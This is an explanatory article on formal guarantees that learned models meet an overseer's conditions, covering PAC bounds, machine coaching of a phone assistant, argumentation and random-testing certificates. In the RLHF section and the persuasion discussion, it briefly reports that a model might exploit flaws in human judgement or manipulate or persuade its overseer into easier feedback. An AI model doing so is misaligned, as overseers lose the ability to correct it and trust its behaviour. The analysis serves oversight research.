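# Formal guarantees that what a model learns is acceptable to its human overseer

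## What it means for learned knowledge to be acceptable

People train many machine-learning models by giving feedback on what the models do. A person compares two answers, corrects a mistake or states a rule, and a training procedure adjusts the model to fit. By the end of training, the person has seen only a sample of the model's behaviour and knows rather little about the rest. Researchers in learning theory and AI safety have tried to reduce this uncertainty by proving that, under certain assumptions, what the model has learned must satisfy a condition the person cares about.

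The *overseer* is the person who gives feedback to train or check a model, or a procedure that stands in for that person. *Learned knowledge* is anything the model acquires in training that its outputs depend on. An *acceptability condition* is a precisely stated requirement on that knowledge, and a *formal guarantee* is a theorem that the condition holds under stated assumptions.

### Approval, condition and truth

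The position paper *Machine Coaching* (Michael, 2019) describes a phone assistant that decides when to silence incoming calls. It starts with a few general rules, including one that forbids interruptions during work meetings. When the user's spouse calls during a meeting, the phone stays silent. The user asks why, the assistant lists the rules it applied, and the user replies that the spouse may interrupt. The assistant adds this as a new rule and ranks it above the older rules that conflict with it.

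An assistant that learned only from the user's behaviour would have a harder time. If the user keeps accepting calls from their spouse during a trip overseas, many of them between midnight and 6 am, and nobody else calls at those hours, the assistant could conclude that the spouse may always interrupt. Michael points out that it would be equally justified in dropping its rule against interruptions at night. Both conclusions fit every call so far, so the user cannot tell which one the assistant has adopted until a stranger calls at 3 am.

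One can ask whether the user objects to what such an assistant does, and whether the assistant meets a written condition, for instance that the user would object to its handling of no more than 5% of calls. One can also ask whether its rules are right, meaning true where they state facts and safe where they guide action. The user's actual yes or no is the *verdict*, and it settles only whether the user objects.

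By chance alone, a user's verdict on an assistant can differ from whether it meets the condition. An assistant that mishandles 10% of calls fails the 5% condition, but if its mistakes are independent, it has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of handling ten calls without a mistake. A user who has seen only those ten calls has nothing to object to. Conversely, an assistant that comfortably meets the condition may silence the one call its user was waiting for, and the user will object.

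A user's verdict can also differ from the truth. One of the assistant's initial rules is that Monday to Friday are working days. A user in London would approve this rule, but it is wrong in countries where Sunday is a working day. Michael also does not assume that the rules users supply are infallible. One user teaches the phone that being abroad on a work trip counts as being at work, which gives the wrong result on a free afternoon during the trip. A user may also reject sound advice. "Do not reply to your spouse's latest message" sounds absurd until the assistant adds that a virus on the phone is sending fake messages to steal data.

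Finally, a model can meet a condition and still produce a bad result. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a model that must speed up a piece of code. The model's version passes every supplied test but has a bug on an untested input. Another example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs where the law demands a full stop, so the better the car meets the condition "drive as people drive", the more often it breaks the law. Mathematics is an exception, because the condition and the desired outcome coincide when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker judges the result.

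A theorem can show whether a condition holds, but determining whether people would approve of what meets it, and whether they would be right to, requires evidence about people and the world.

### What a model learns, and how much of it a guarantee covers

The phone assistant stores its learned knowledge as a list of rules that the user can read. Most current systems store theirs in forms that are harder to read. Some contain a *reward model*, a function that scores each piece of behaviour by how much the overseer would like it. Many contain a *policy*, which maps each situation to an action or to a set of probabilities over actions. An overseer can test either one on some cases, but never on all of them. A large neural network also encodes beliefs about the world and the people it deals with as patterns across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. No line in the file of weights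 corresponds to "this user is at work", so an overseer can examine such beliefs only indirectly.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has played a large part in training language models, produces both a reward model and a policy. In the common version described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the overseer sees two stretches of behaviour, such as two replies to one question, and picks the better one. A statistical model of the overseer assumes that if the items have scores R₁ and R₂, the overseer prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The training procedure finds the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable, trains the policy to earn high scores from it, and repeats both steps with fresh comparisons.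 The formula allows for random mistakes but has no term for an overseer who errs in the same direction every time. Kaufmann and colleagues report an ongoing debate about this weakness, which may lead a policy to exploit errors in human judgement or manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

A guarantee may cover only the answers that the learned knowledge produces, whatever form that knowledge takes. This is enough for many purposes. But the two assistants from the overseas trip followed different rules even though they gave the same answers on every recorded call. A user who cares about the next call therefore has a reason to ask about the rules as well.

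Michael distinguishes objective guarantees, that a machine's decisions are correct by some external standard, from subjective guarantees, that a particular user finds its explanations convincing. A user may accept the advice to turn the phone off at night but not be convinced by the explanation that this will reduce their carbon footprint. In Michael's coaching protocol, the overseer reviews the rules that support a decision, and so objects to a rule they do not recognise even when the phone's decision was correct.

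A guarantee about the model itself is even more ambitious. To get one, theorists look for an *acceptability predicate*, a property of the whole model that rules out some dangerous trait, whatever inputs the model later receives.

### The PAC guarantee

Most guarantees about answers derive from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Valiant treated learning as the acquisition of knowledge without explicit programming, and studied which classes of concepts a machine could provably learn in a feasible number of steps. The learner receives examples at their natural frequencies and can also submit cases to an oracle that answers yes or no. Valiant noted that the oracle could be a human expert.

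The result is a guarantee with two tolerances, which gave the theory its name, *probably approximately correct* (PAC). "Approximately" means that the learned rule errs on at most a fraction ε of cases. "Probably" means that this holds with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky training sample can always mislead the learner. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) derives how many examples suffice when the learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate rules, called the *hypothesis class*.

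Let the phone assistant keep any candidate that agrees with the user's verdicts on all m training calls. Consider a bad candidate, one that errs on more than a fraction ε of calls. It agrees with the verdict on a random call with probability below 1 − ε, and on m independent calls with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which never exceeds e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that even one of them survives all m calls is at most |H|·e^(−εm). That chance falls to δ or below once

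m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 1,000 candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 6.91 + 4.61 = 11.51. Dividing by 0.05 gives 230.3, so 231 calls are enough. Lowering δ to 0.001 raises the number only to 277. With δ kept at 0.01, a million candidates would require only 369 calls. Halving ε, however, doubles the number of calls required.

The logarithm can still be large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that can be written as a C++ program of up to a billion bits. That class is finite, but with the same ε and δ the bound is about 14 billion labelled calls, more than any user will ever answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that, for modern neural networks, the available complexity measures often give bounds too loose to explain how well the networks generalise in practice.

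The proof depends on three assumptions. First, the training cases must be independent draws. A week of calls about a single crisis at work provides far less information than the same number of calls spread over a year. Second, the cases in training and in use must come from the same fixed distribution. Third, some candidate in H must match the overseer's verdicts perfectly, which the textbook calls *realizability*. This third assumption fails if the user's decisions depend on mood and the phone has no sensor for mood.

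Without realizability, the sufficient number of calls rises to 2·ln(2|H|/δ)/ε², which for the same figures is 9,765 instead of 231. The guarantee also weakens, because it only places the learned rule's error rate within ε of that of the best candidate in the class, which may be poor. A guarantee still requires a hypothesis class. By the No-Free-Lunch theorem, for any learner of yes-or-no labels that sees fewer than half of the possible cases, there is a task that some rule labels perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error rate of 12.5% or more.

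Even when all three assumptions hold, the guarantee defines "acceptable" by the judgment of whoever supplied the labels. If the user wrongly believes that no urgent call ever comes from an unknown number, the phone will learn that belief from 231 honest verdicts with 99% confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua make the general point that a PAC guarantee extends success on the sampled cases to expected success under the same measure of loss and the same distribution, but does not by itself establish that the true objective is met. They propose replacing the single measure with many *proxy requirements*, each representing one aspect of what people want.

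### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which a model was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a cow detector that has seen cows only in grassy fields. If it has learned to recognise the grass, it will do well on test pictures from the same fields but fail on a cow standing on sand. RLHF can produce a shift without any change in the outside world, because training alters the policy's behaviour, and the reward model must then score behaviour unlike anything in the comparisons it was trained on. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) starts from the result that no algorithm can cope with an arbitrary shift. Theorists can instead offer a learner that declines to answer in some cases. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), Klivans, Stavropoulos and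 Vasilyan describe a learner that compares its labelled training cases with unlabelled cases from the new setting. If the comparison succeeds, the learner returns a rule with low error in the new setting, and when the two distributions are equal, the comparison succeeds with high probability. However, as *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* notes, such algorithms reject an entire set of new cases over a tiny shift. An alternative lets the learner abstain on individual cases. Because the new cases are unlabelled, the comparison also cannot reveal that the user has changed jobs and now wants different calls to ring.

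### Average case and worst case

The error rate ε in a PAC guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose that 1% of a user's calls come from a hospital where a parent is ill, and the phone silences all of them but makes no other errors. Its error rate is 1%, well within the 5% the guarantee allows. About one in ten random samples of 231 calls would contain no hospital calls. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same problem in driving. A model that predicts human steering on wide, empty roads slightly better than another can have a lower average imitation loss, even though it handles rare hazards far worse and is catastrophically less safe.

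A *worst-case* guarantee excludes this by covering every case, however rare. PAC theorems hold "for every distribution", which here means for any mix of calls, but for each mix they bound only the average error. A definition can combine the two kinds of guarantee. Valiant's original definition required that, with high probability, the learned program never answers yes on any input where the true answer is no, but allowed it to miss a small fraction of the cases where the answer is yes. For a phone, that would mean never letting a forbidden call ring and occasionally silencing a permitted one. Whether this is the right choice depends on which mistake does more harm, and it is clearly wrong for the user with a parent in hospital, for whom missing a permitted call is worse.

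A reader can therefore judge a guarantee about learned knowledge only if it states four things. The first is the acceptability condition, which for the phone with 231 training calls is that the phone's choice matches the user's verdict. The second is the model of the overseer, who here answers every training call consistently, by a rule that is among the 1,000 candidates. The third is the model of the environment, in which calls arrive independently and next year's mix is the same as this year's. The fourth is the strength of the conclusion, which for the phone is 99% confidence that the average error is at most 5%, with no protection for any particular call.

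## Proofs that a human coach will stop objecting

The guarantee for the phone with 231 training calls limits how often the phone mishandles a call, but the phone could still handle calls well for reasons its user would find absurd. Michael wanted to guarantee that the reasons are acceptable too. He proved that if a phone explains each decision and takes advice in return, then after enough calls its user will object to almost none of its explanations. He calls this exchange *machine coaching* and the overseer the *coach*.

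### From advice to arguments

The idea of improving a program by telling it things goes back to 1959, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the *advice taker*, a program that would store what it knew as sentences of logic and deduce from them what to do. In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home has to get to the airport, and the program should deduce that the next step is to walk to the car. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel heard the paper and objected that one of its premises was false. If "at" means "near", then A can be at B, and B at C, without A being at C, and Bar-Hillel thought a machine should not habitually reason from false premises. McCarthy answered that he had not meant "near", and that he intended the logic to be faultless "although its premises cannot be guaranteed". Michael's theorem is limited in the same way, because it covers what follows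 from the coach's advice but not the advice itself.

Ordinary deduction works poorly with advice that has exceptions. Kakas and Michael (2020), in *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a bag of beans. Every bean so far has been white, so a learner concludes that all the beans are white, and then a small black one turns up. In classical logic the conclusion is now false, although it may still be useful for guessing the color of the next bean. Kakas and Michael keep it as an argument for "white", but let the more specific argument that small beans from this bag are black override it.

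Dung (1995) had already defined when an argument survives such a contest. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set of arguments if the set attacks each of the argument's attackers. *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* notes that Dung's theory assumes nothing about the inner structure of an argument or what makes one argument attack another. The theory also has no audience, so an argument can be acceptable even if everyone who reads it finds it ridiculous. Michael builds arguments from rules and adds a coach who judges them.

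### How the phone reaches a decision

A *context* is the list of facts the phone has about one call, such as the day, the time, the caller's number and what the user's calendar shows. Michael treats these facts as beyond dispute. A *rule* has one or more conditions and a single conclusion. A *knowledge base* is a finite list of rules together with *priorities*, which settle which of two rules with opposite conclusions is stronger. Two opposing rules may have no priority between them.

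An *argument* is a chain of rules that leads from facts in the context to a conclusion, with no unnecessary rules. One argument *attacks* another if its conclusion contradicts a step in the other's chain, unless the rule behind that step has priority over the attacker's last rule. A fact in the context also attacks any chain that contradicts it.

The *grounded model* is the set of arguments that the following procedure accepts. The procedure starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then discards every argument that an accepted one attacks, accepts every argument whose attackers have all been discarded, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. Each context has exactly one grounded model. If two arguments attack each other and no accepted third argument attacks either of them, neither is in the grounded model.

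A knowledge base with t rules can yield about 2^t arguments, or about a billion for 30 rules. Michael therefore has the machine record only the rules that appear in the grounded model, and he proves that a program can find them in time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base and the context. The phone shows its user these rules as an explanation.

Michael's phone leaves the factory with six rules:

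- r1: Monday to Friday are not days off.
- r2: From 9 am to 5 pm, unless it is a day off, the user is at work.
- r3: From midnight to 6 am, callers may not interrupt.
- r4: If the user is at work and in a meeting, callers may not interrupt.
- r5: If the user is at work, the ringing volume is low.
- r6: If a call arrives and the caller may not interrupt, ringing is off.

The user is in a meeting at 11:30 on a Tuesday when a call arrives from number S, which belongs to the user's spouse. It is not a day off (r1), so the user is at work (r2). The caller may not interrupt (r4), so the phone turns ringing off (r6). No rule contradicts any of these steps, so the whole chain is in the grounded model.

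The user then says, "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" The phone adds rule r7, which lets a caller with number S interrupt, and gives it priority over r3 and r4. When the same call arrives again, the phone still concludes from r1 and r2 that the user is at work. But r7 supplies an argument that the caller may interrupt, and this attacks every chain that passes through r4. Those chains cannot attack back, because r7 has priority over r4. The phone therefore accepts the argument from r7 and discards the chain that ended in silence. It rings quietly, because r5 still applies.

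The phone still silences a colleague's call during the same meeting, because r7 does not apply to the colleague's number. At 3 am it silences a stranger's call but lets the spouse's through. The user's one sentence settled a question that a week of accepted calls from overseas had left open.

If r4 had priority over r7, the phone would have stayed silent. With no priority between them, the two arguments would have attacked each other and neither would have been accepted. Nothing would have supported turning ringing off, so the phone would have rung, but the user's permission could not have served as the explanation.

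### When the coach has nothing to say

Michael represents the coach by a *feedback function*, f, which takes a case x and the machine's answer y and returns either a piece of advice or a value that means "no advice". Every case must have at least one answer that draws no advice. The theorem therefore does not apply to a user who objects both when the phone rings during meetings and when it misses calls during meetings, because neither answer would satisfy that user.

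A model is *conformant*, up to a tolerance ε, if its answers on a random case draw advice with probability at most ε. A *conformant learner* is an algorithm that produces such a model with probability at least 1 − δ, for any distribution of cases and any feedback function in a given class. It is *efficient* if its running time is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of the cases and the size of the feedback function.

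This is Valiant's PAC definition with a different target. The learner only has to find answers that the coach doesn't object to. It doesn't have to predict what the coach would say about an answer, and the coach's advice need not contain the right answer. In slides for a talk later that year, *Acceptable Explanations through Machine Coaching* (2019), Michael compares the coach with a teacher who labels examples and a programmer who writes parts of the program. The coach's job is to recognise mistakes in what the machine has produced.

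What the theorem guarantees depends entirely on f. If f never returns advice, every phone is conformant from its first call. If one user's rules let a spouse interrupt meetings and another's forbid it, the same algorithm will produce two phones that treat the same call in opposite ways, and the theorem will hold for both. The guarantee is therefore subjective in Michael's sense.

For his theorem Michael picks one way of giving feedback. The coach has a private knowledge base, which has its own grounded model for every call. After each call the phone shows the coach the rules it used, and the coach looks for four faults:

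- *Unrecognized*: the phone used a rule that is not in the coach's knowledge base. Suppose that the phone has watched the user pick up the spouse's calls and has rewritten r6 to make an exception for number S. When a stranger calls during a meeting, the phone correctly stays silent, but the user has never had a rule about silencing "everyone except S" and objects.
- *Superfluous*: the phone listed a rule that plays no part in any argument, such as the night rule r3 for a call at 11:30 am.
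- *Incomplete*: the phone left out a rule that is in the coach's grounded model and that would have formed part of an argument. A phone that rings at full volume on a Saturday may lack the user's rule that a work trip abroad counts as being at work.
- *Indefensible*: the coach has an argument that attacks one of the phone's, and nothing in the coach's own grounded model attacks it back. This is the fault in silencing the spouse on Tuesday. The user could also call that explanation incomplete, since it lacks r7, and the phone would learn the same rule either way.

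If the coach finds none of these faults, it gives the feedback "no advice". It does so only when the phone's rules are exactly those in the coach's own grounded model for that call. A missing rule would make the explanation incomplete. An extra rule would be unrecognized, superfluous, or part of an argument that the coach does not accept, and in the last case some attack on the argument would have no reply. A conformant phone therefore gives the user's own reasons on all but a fraction ε of calls. This guarantee is stronger than one about answers alone, but it does not cover rules and priorities that matter only on rare calls.

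### The theorem and its proof

Michael's Theorem 4.3 assumes that the coach follows the protocol above and that the coach's private rules fit into a single order, from weakest to strongest, that agrees with all their priorities. Under these assumptions, an efficient conformant learner exists. It can take calls as they come and never has to invent test cases.

Michael sketches the proof. The learner starts with no rules. For each call, it shows the coach the rules in its current grounded model. If the coach objects, the learner removes any rule the coach calls unrecognized or superfluous, or adds the rules the coach names and gives them priority over existing rules that conflict with them. It stops after m calls in a row without an objection.

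This learner takes all its rules from the coach, so it never shows an unrecognized rule. It also shows only rules from its own grounded model, so it never shows a superfluous one. The objections to such rules matter only for a machine that has rules from another source, as the phone does.

Michael leaves the choice of m to standard PAC techniques. The calculation is the same as for the phone's 1,000 candidate rules, except that the successive versions of the learner's knowledge base take the place of the candidates. A bad version is one whose explanations the coach would object to on more than a fraction ε of calls. If the learner goes through at most N versions, the chance that any bad one gets through m fresh calls without an objection is at most N·e^(−εm). This falls to δ when

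m = ln(N/δ) / ε.

With N = 200 and ε = δ = 0.05, ln(4,000) is 8.29, and dividing by 0.05 gives 165.9, so the learner can stop after 166 calls in a row without an objection. In the worst case, each earlier version gets through 165 calls without an objection and draws one on the next, so coaching takes 33,200 calls, or about nine years at ten calls a day. Poor versions usually fail much sooner. For example, one that draws objections on a fifth of calls lasts five calls on average.

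If N is not known in advance, the learner can make the test longer for each new version. If version i must go ln(i(i + 1)/δ)/ε calls without an objection, its chance of passing wrongly is at most δ/(i(i + 1)), and these chances add up to at most δ however many versions there are. The 200th version would then need 272 such calls instead of 166.

The sketch does not bound N, the number of versions, so it does not show that coaching ends in polynomial time. Each correction teaches the phone a rule, but the coach may have to teach the same rule several times, so N may exceed the number of rules the coach has.

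Suppose the coach has three rules, from weakest to strongest: no interruptions in meetings, the spouse may interrupt, and no interruptions during a talk. A stranger calls during a talk, and the phone learns the talk rule. The spouse calls one evening, and the phone learns the spouse rule, which it places above the talk rule. When the spouse next calls during a talk, the phone rings, the coach objects, and the phone moves the talk rule above the spouse rule. A stranger then calls during a meeting, and the phone learns the meeting rule and places it above the spouse rule. When the spouse calls during a meeting, the coach names the spouse rule, and the phone moves it above both of the others. The spouse rule is now wrongly above the talk rule again, so the coach has to repeat the earlier correction the next time the spouse calls during a talk.

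That makes six corrections for three rules. If the coach's rules alternately forbid and allow interruptions, and the calls arrive in the worst order, four rules take 11 corrections, five take 19 and twenty take 28,655. The number of corrections grows exponentially, as fast as the Fibonacci sequence. The theorem may well still be true. Random calls may seldom arrive in such a bad order, and a learner that raised the spouse rule only above the meeting rule, which had just overridden it, would have kept what it had learned about talks. But a full proof would have to show that one of these is enough, which the sketch does not do.

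### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the coach's rules stay fixed. If the user and their spouse separate, the user no longer recognises r7, and the assurance from 166 quiet calls no longer applies. The phone can learn the new rules, but it has to restart its count of quiet calls.

The rules may also not fit into a single order of priority. A user might let their spouse interrupt staff meetings, put staff meetings before calls from clients, let clients interrupt job interviews, and put job interviews before calls from their spouse. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a circle. More generally, Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022) point out in *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* that people have only approximate access to the policy in their heads, and that there may be no policy that agrees with all the advice a person gives. This is partly why they ran their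 trials with algorithms in place of human coaches.

The protocol also demands a lot of the user, who as coach has to read the explanation of every call, including those the phone handled correctly, and compare it with everything their own rules imply. Michael cites psychological research suggesting that people are lazy when they produce arguments alone but demanding when they judge other people's. He hypothesizes that his protocol suits human coaches, and proposes to test this by measuring their mental effort. Markos and colleagues list fatigue among the obstacles to a long study with people. Fatigue is a serious problem here because the learner counts silence as approval. If a user stops reading the explanations after a week, the phone will get its 166 calls without an objection, however bad its rules are.

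The phone's version of a rule must also match what the coach means by it. The user's rule is about a spouse, but the phone's is about number S, so it doesn't apply when the spouse borrows a colleague's phone in an emergency. Ioannou and Michael (2024) built a system that translates conditional sentences in everyday language into logic, using translation rules that a person can also coach. This makes advice easier to give, but the translation rules are then also learned, so someone has to check them.

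Facts can also be wrong. If a cancelled meeting is still in the calendar, the phone will silence a call because of it. The protocol's four objections are all about rules, so the user cannot say that there was no meeting.

Like any PAC result, the theorem assumes that future calls come from the same distribution as the calls during coaching, but coaching may change that distribution. Once the spouse discovers that calls get through during meetings, the spouse may make more of them, including some that the user would not want put through. Michael lists the effects of a machine's predictions on the world as a question for further work.

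Finally, the assumptions and the guarantee can all hold even when the coach is wrong. Suppose a user believes the phone company's "suspected spam" label is always right, and has a private rule that silences every call with that label. A hospital's number carries the label by mistake. The phone learns the rule, silences the hospital and gives the rule as its reason, and the user does not object. If the manufacturer had installed a rule that lets hospitals through, the user would not have recognised it, and the phone would have had to delete it. Michael accepts that coaching only replaces bias with bias closer to the user's own. He recommends it for repetitive, personal tasks in which mistakes do no critical harm.

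### Conversations in which either side can change its mind

In machine coaching, only the machine learns, even when the coach is mistaken. In *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain*, Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues (2023) propose a protocol in which either side can learn. A person and a machine exchange predictions and explanations about a case, and each replies with one of four messages: *ratify* (I agree), *refute* (I disagree), *revise* (I have changed my view to match yours) or *reject* (I cannot understand your message at all).

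An exchange is *one-way intelligible* for the person if the person ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is *two-way intelligible* if the same is also true of the machine. Refutations alone do not count, because a refutation does not show whether the person understood the explanation and disagreed or failed to follow it. Baskar and colleagues also describe a "lucky" machine that keeps getting the right answer with gibberish explanations. The person refutes every explanation, so the exchange never becomes intelligible for them.

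Baskar and colleagues tested their definitions on an earlier study in which a radiologist reviewed a program's Covid-19 diagnoses and explanations for 30 chest X-rays. They counted 17 replies as ratifications, 11 as refutations and 2 as rejections. In four cases the radiologist judged the diagnosis correct but the explanation incomplete or wrong, so a test of the diagnoses alone would have passed all four. Each exchange ended after one reply because the program could not revise its model, so the study could not show whether further discussion would have produced agreement.

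The theorems about this protocol concern single conversations. One shows that a conversation must end if there is a cap on how often the same kind of step can repeat. It may end without agreement, because the machine and the person can keep refuting each other until they reach the cap. The proof also assumes that both sides share a standard for when two predictions match and two explanations agree, which is the problem of shared vocabulary again. The theorems have no counterpart to Michael's ε, so a successful conversation about one X-ray guarantees nothing about the next.

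Coaching has no link to the truth, but Baskar and colleagues provide one by allowing for an *oracle*, an infallible source of correct answers, such as an experiment. If either side has the oracle's answer for a case, it must stick to that answer. The two sides can then agree only on the oracle's prediction, provided that "matches" is transitive, meaning that if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c. The agreed explanation may still be wrong, because the oracle supplies only a prediction.

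When both sides can change, agreement may also come from persuasion. In Rago, Li and Toni (2023), *Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges*, a machine and a simulated human each have a private set of arguments, with starting scores that represent their biases. They take turns revealing arguments until they agree or run out of useful ones. Some versions of the machine choose the arguments most likely to change the human's mind, and the strongest argument was not always the most effective. An overseer may therefore stop objecting to such a machine because the overseer's own view has changed. Michael's theorem excludes this by keeping the coach's rules fixed, which also prevents the coach from learning anything.

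### Coachable rules on top of a neural network

Neural networks can use human advice without becoming understandable to humans. Baskar and colleagues cite drug-design experiments on 73 datasets in which networks were given chemists' knowledge, written as logical statements. This improved the predictions of one type of network on 71 datasets and of another on 63. By Baskar and colleagues' definitions, the chemists were intelligible to the networks. But the researchers who ran the experiments noted that chemists could not understand the resulting models.

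Michael (2023), in *Autodidactic and coachable neural architectures*, separates the two kinds of knowledge. A neural network interprets the raw data, and a list of rules turns its output into a decision. People coach only the rules. In the phone example, a network could detect from the microphone's audio whether the user is in a meeting, and r4 would use this output as one of its conditions.

The network still needs training, and users seldom label sounds. Kakas and Michael describe how to obtain labels by reasoning backwards from decisions, which is called *abduction*. A program uses the rules and the correct decision to work out what the network should have output, then trains the network to output it. The rules don't need the smooth mathematical form that neural training normally requires. Training can then alternate between updating the network with the rules fixed and changing the rules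 with the network fixed.

Theorem 4.3 takes the facts of each call as given, so in such a system it covers the rules but not the network that supplies the facts. Abduction can also pass mistakes from the rules to the network. Suppose a user is at a funeral on a weekday at 11:30, a stranger calls, and the user confirms that the phone was right to stay silent. The phone's rules can explain this only if the user was in a meeting, so the program trains the network to report a meeting. If this happens often enough, the network will learn to classify funerals as meetings. The phone will then explain its silence with rules the user recognises, and the user will have no objection that the protocol allows.

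## Certifying acceptability by random testing

Machine coaching gives a guarantee about a phone only if the user has coached it call by call. A tester can instead take a finished model from any source and measure how often it fails on cases drawn at random. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work out what such a test can prove when the overseer cares about many different things at once.

### Requirements with thresholds

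In their definition, a proxy requirement has three parts: a loss function ℓ that scores the model's behaviour on a case, a distribution D of cases, and an acceptable-loss threshold τ. A model meets the requirement if its average loss on cases from D is at most τ. For the phone, one requirement could be to silence no more than 2% of calls from hospitals. The loss is 1 for a silenced call and 0 otherwise, D contains only hospital calls, and τ is 0.02. The phone that stayed within its 5% limit while silencing every hospital call would have an average loss of 1 on this requirement, so it would fail.

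The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim of *Aligned-PAC learning*, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their framework, is to find a model h that minimises

P( average loss of h on D > τ ), with (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T.

This is the probability that h violates a randomly drawn requirement.

Their driving example shows why each requirement needs its own distribution and threshold. Suppose car A has an imitation loss of 0.10 on ordinary roads and hits half of all hazards, while car B has an imitation loss of 0.11 and hits 1% of hazards. If one situation in a thousand is a hazard, A has the lower average loss, 0.100 against 0.110. Giving hazards half the total weight puts B ahead, 0.06 against 0.30. But under that weighting, car C, which imitates people perfectly on ordinary roads and hits 5% of hazards, beats both with 0.025. With separate thresholds of 0.15 for imitation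 and 0.02 for collisions, only B meets both requirements. C's better imitation cannot offset its collisions, because it gets no credit for beating the imitation threshold.

Each requirement is still an average over its own cases. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can meet a requirement on average and still fail systematically for some group of users. With several requirements, different groups may suffer different failures, so the model can meet every requirement on average without meeting all of them for anyone. They instead train models to keep the loss below the threshold on almost every case. Because the learner sees only a sample, it can at best guarantee that the loss stays within this limit on all but a fraction ε of cases. Even this guarantee can require an unlimited number of examples when the best solution depends heavily on very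 rare cases.

### Measuring the mis-alignment gap

A developer who has trained a model on a known list of requirements may want to know whether it does as well on the rest of T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure the model's *risk* by squaring the amount by which its loss exceeds each requirement's threshold, then averaging over the requirements. Requirements that the model meets contribute zero. The *mis-alignment gap* is the risk over T minus the risk over the training list. A small gap alone doesn't show that the model is acceptable, because the risk may be high on both.

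To estimate the gap, the tester draws N fresh requirements from T and k fresh examples for each, and computes the average squared excess. The tester then does the same with N random draws from the training list and subtracts. Theorem 1 states that the result is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is 800 × 4.382, which rounds up to 3,506 fresh requirements. Each requirement needs 10 examples, so the two estimates use 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. Unlike the PAC bound, the formula has no term for the number of candidate models, because the tester examines only one model, which is fixed before the draws.

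Because the excess is squared, ε = 0.1 is a weaker guarantee than it looks. If the model meets all its training requirements and the estimated gap is zero, the true risk may still be 0.1. The model could then exceed every threshold in T by about 0.32, the square root of 0.1. For example, a car limited to hitting 2% of hazards could hit about a third of them. To limit a uniform excess to 0.05, the tester would need ε = 0.0025, which would raise N to about 5.6 million.

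Squaring also introduces a bias. Suppose a model fails on exactly half the cases of a requirement whose threshold is 0.5. It meets the requirement, so its true excess is zero. But in a sample of k cases, the failure rate will sometimes exceed one half and add to the score, with nothing subtracted when it falls below. The expected score is therefore exactly 1/(8k), or 0.0125 with ten examples. Drawing more requirements does not remove this bias, because the average still converges to the wrong value. This is why k has to grow as ε shrinks, and the total number of examples grows as 1/ε³.

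A *multilevel estimator* reduces this growth to 1/ε². It first scores many requirements on one example each, which gives a badly biased estimate, and then estimates how much the score would change with 2 examples, 4, 8 and so on. For each correction, the tester splits a requirement's examples into halves and subtracts the average of the two halves' scores from the score of the whole. In the example above, if one case of a pair fails and the other succeeds, the pair's average loss is 0.5, which scores 0. The two cases score 0.25 and 0 separately, so the correction is −0.125. Adding the corrections to the one-example estimate gives an estimate of the expected score at the finest level. Corrections at fine levels use many examples each, but they vary little because the errors in the two halves largely cancel, so the tester needs only a few of them.

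With the constants in the proof and δ = 0.05, the multilevel method needs fewer examples than the simple method only once ε falls to about 0.0015, where both need about 20 billion. At ε = 0.1, it needs about 4 million examples and a million fresh requirements, far more than the simple method. Better constants may exist, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also prove that, in the worst case, the number of fresh requirements must grow as 1/ε² for any method, even one that is given each requirement's exact score.

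### A pass-or-fail certificate

An overseer who only wants to know whether to accept a model can do with far fewer requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose drawing n requirements with k examples each and accepting the model only if its average loss on the sample is within the threshold every time. By Theorem 4, it is enough to take

n = 2·ln(1/δ)/ε and k = ln 2/(2γ²), both rounded up.

A model that exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a fraction ε of requirements then passes with probability at most δ. For ε = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the tester needs 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in all. The test needs so few examples because it does not have to judge each requirement reliably. With 35 examples it detects a violation larger than γ at least half the time, and a model with many such violations is likely to have several among the 60 requirements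 tested.

The test can also reject good models. Suppose a model errs on 2% of cases where every requirement allows 5%. It passes a requirement if it makes at most one error in 35 cases, which happens about 85% of the time, so its chance of passing all 60 is about 1 in 24,000. A margin of 0.1 is also too generous for strict requirements. If the limit on silenced hospital calls is 2%, for example, the margin tolerates 12%. Lowering γ to 0.02 helps with both problems. The test then needs 867 examples per requirement, or 52,020 in all, and the good model almost always passes.

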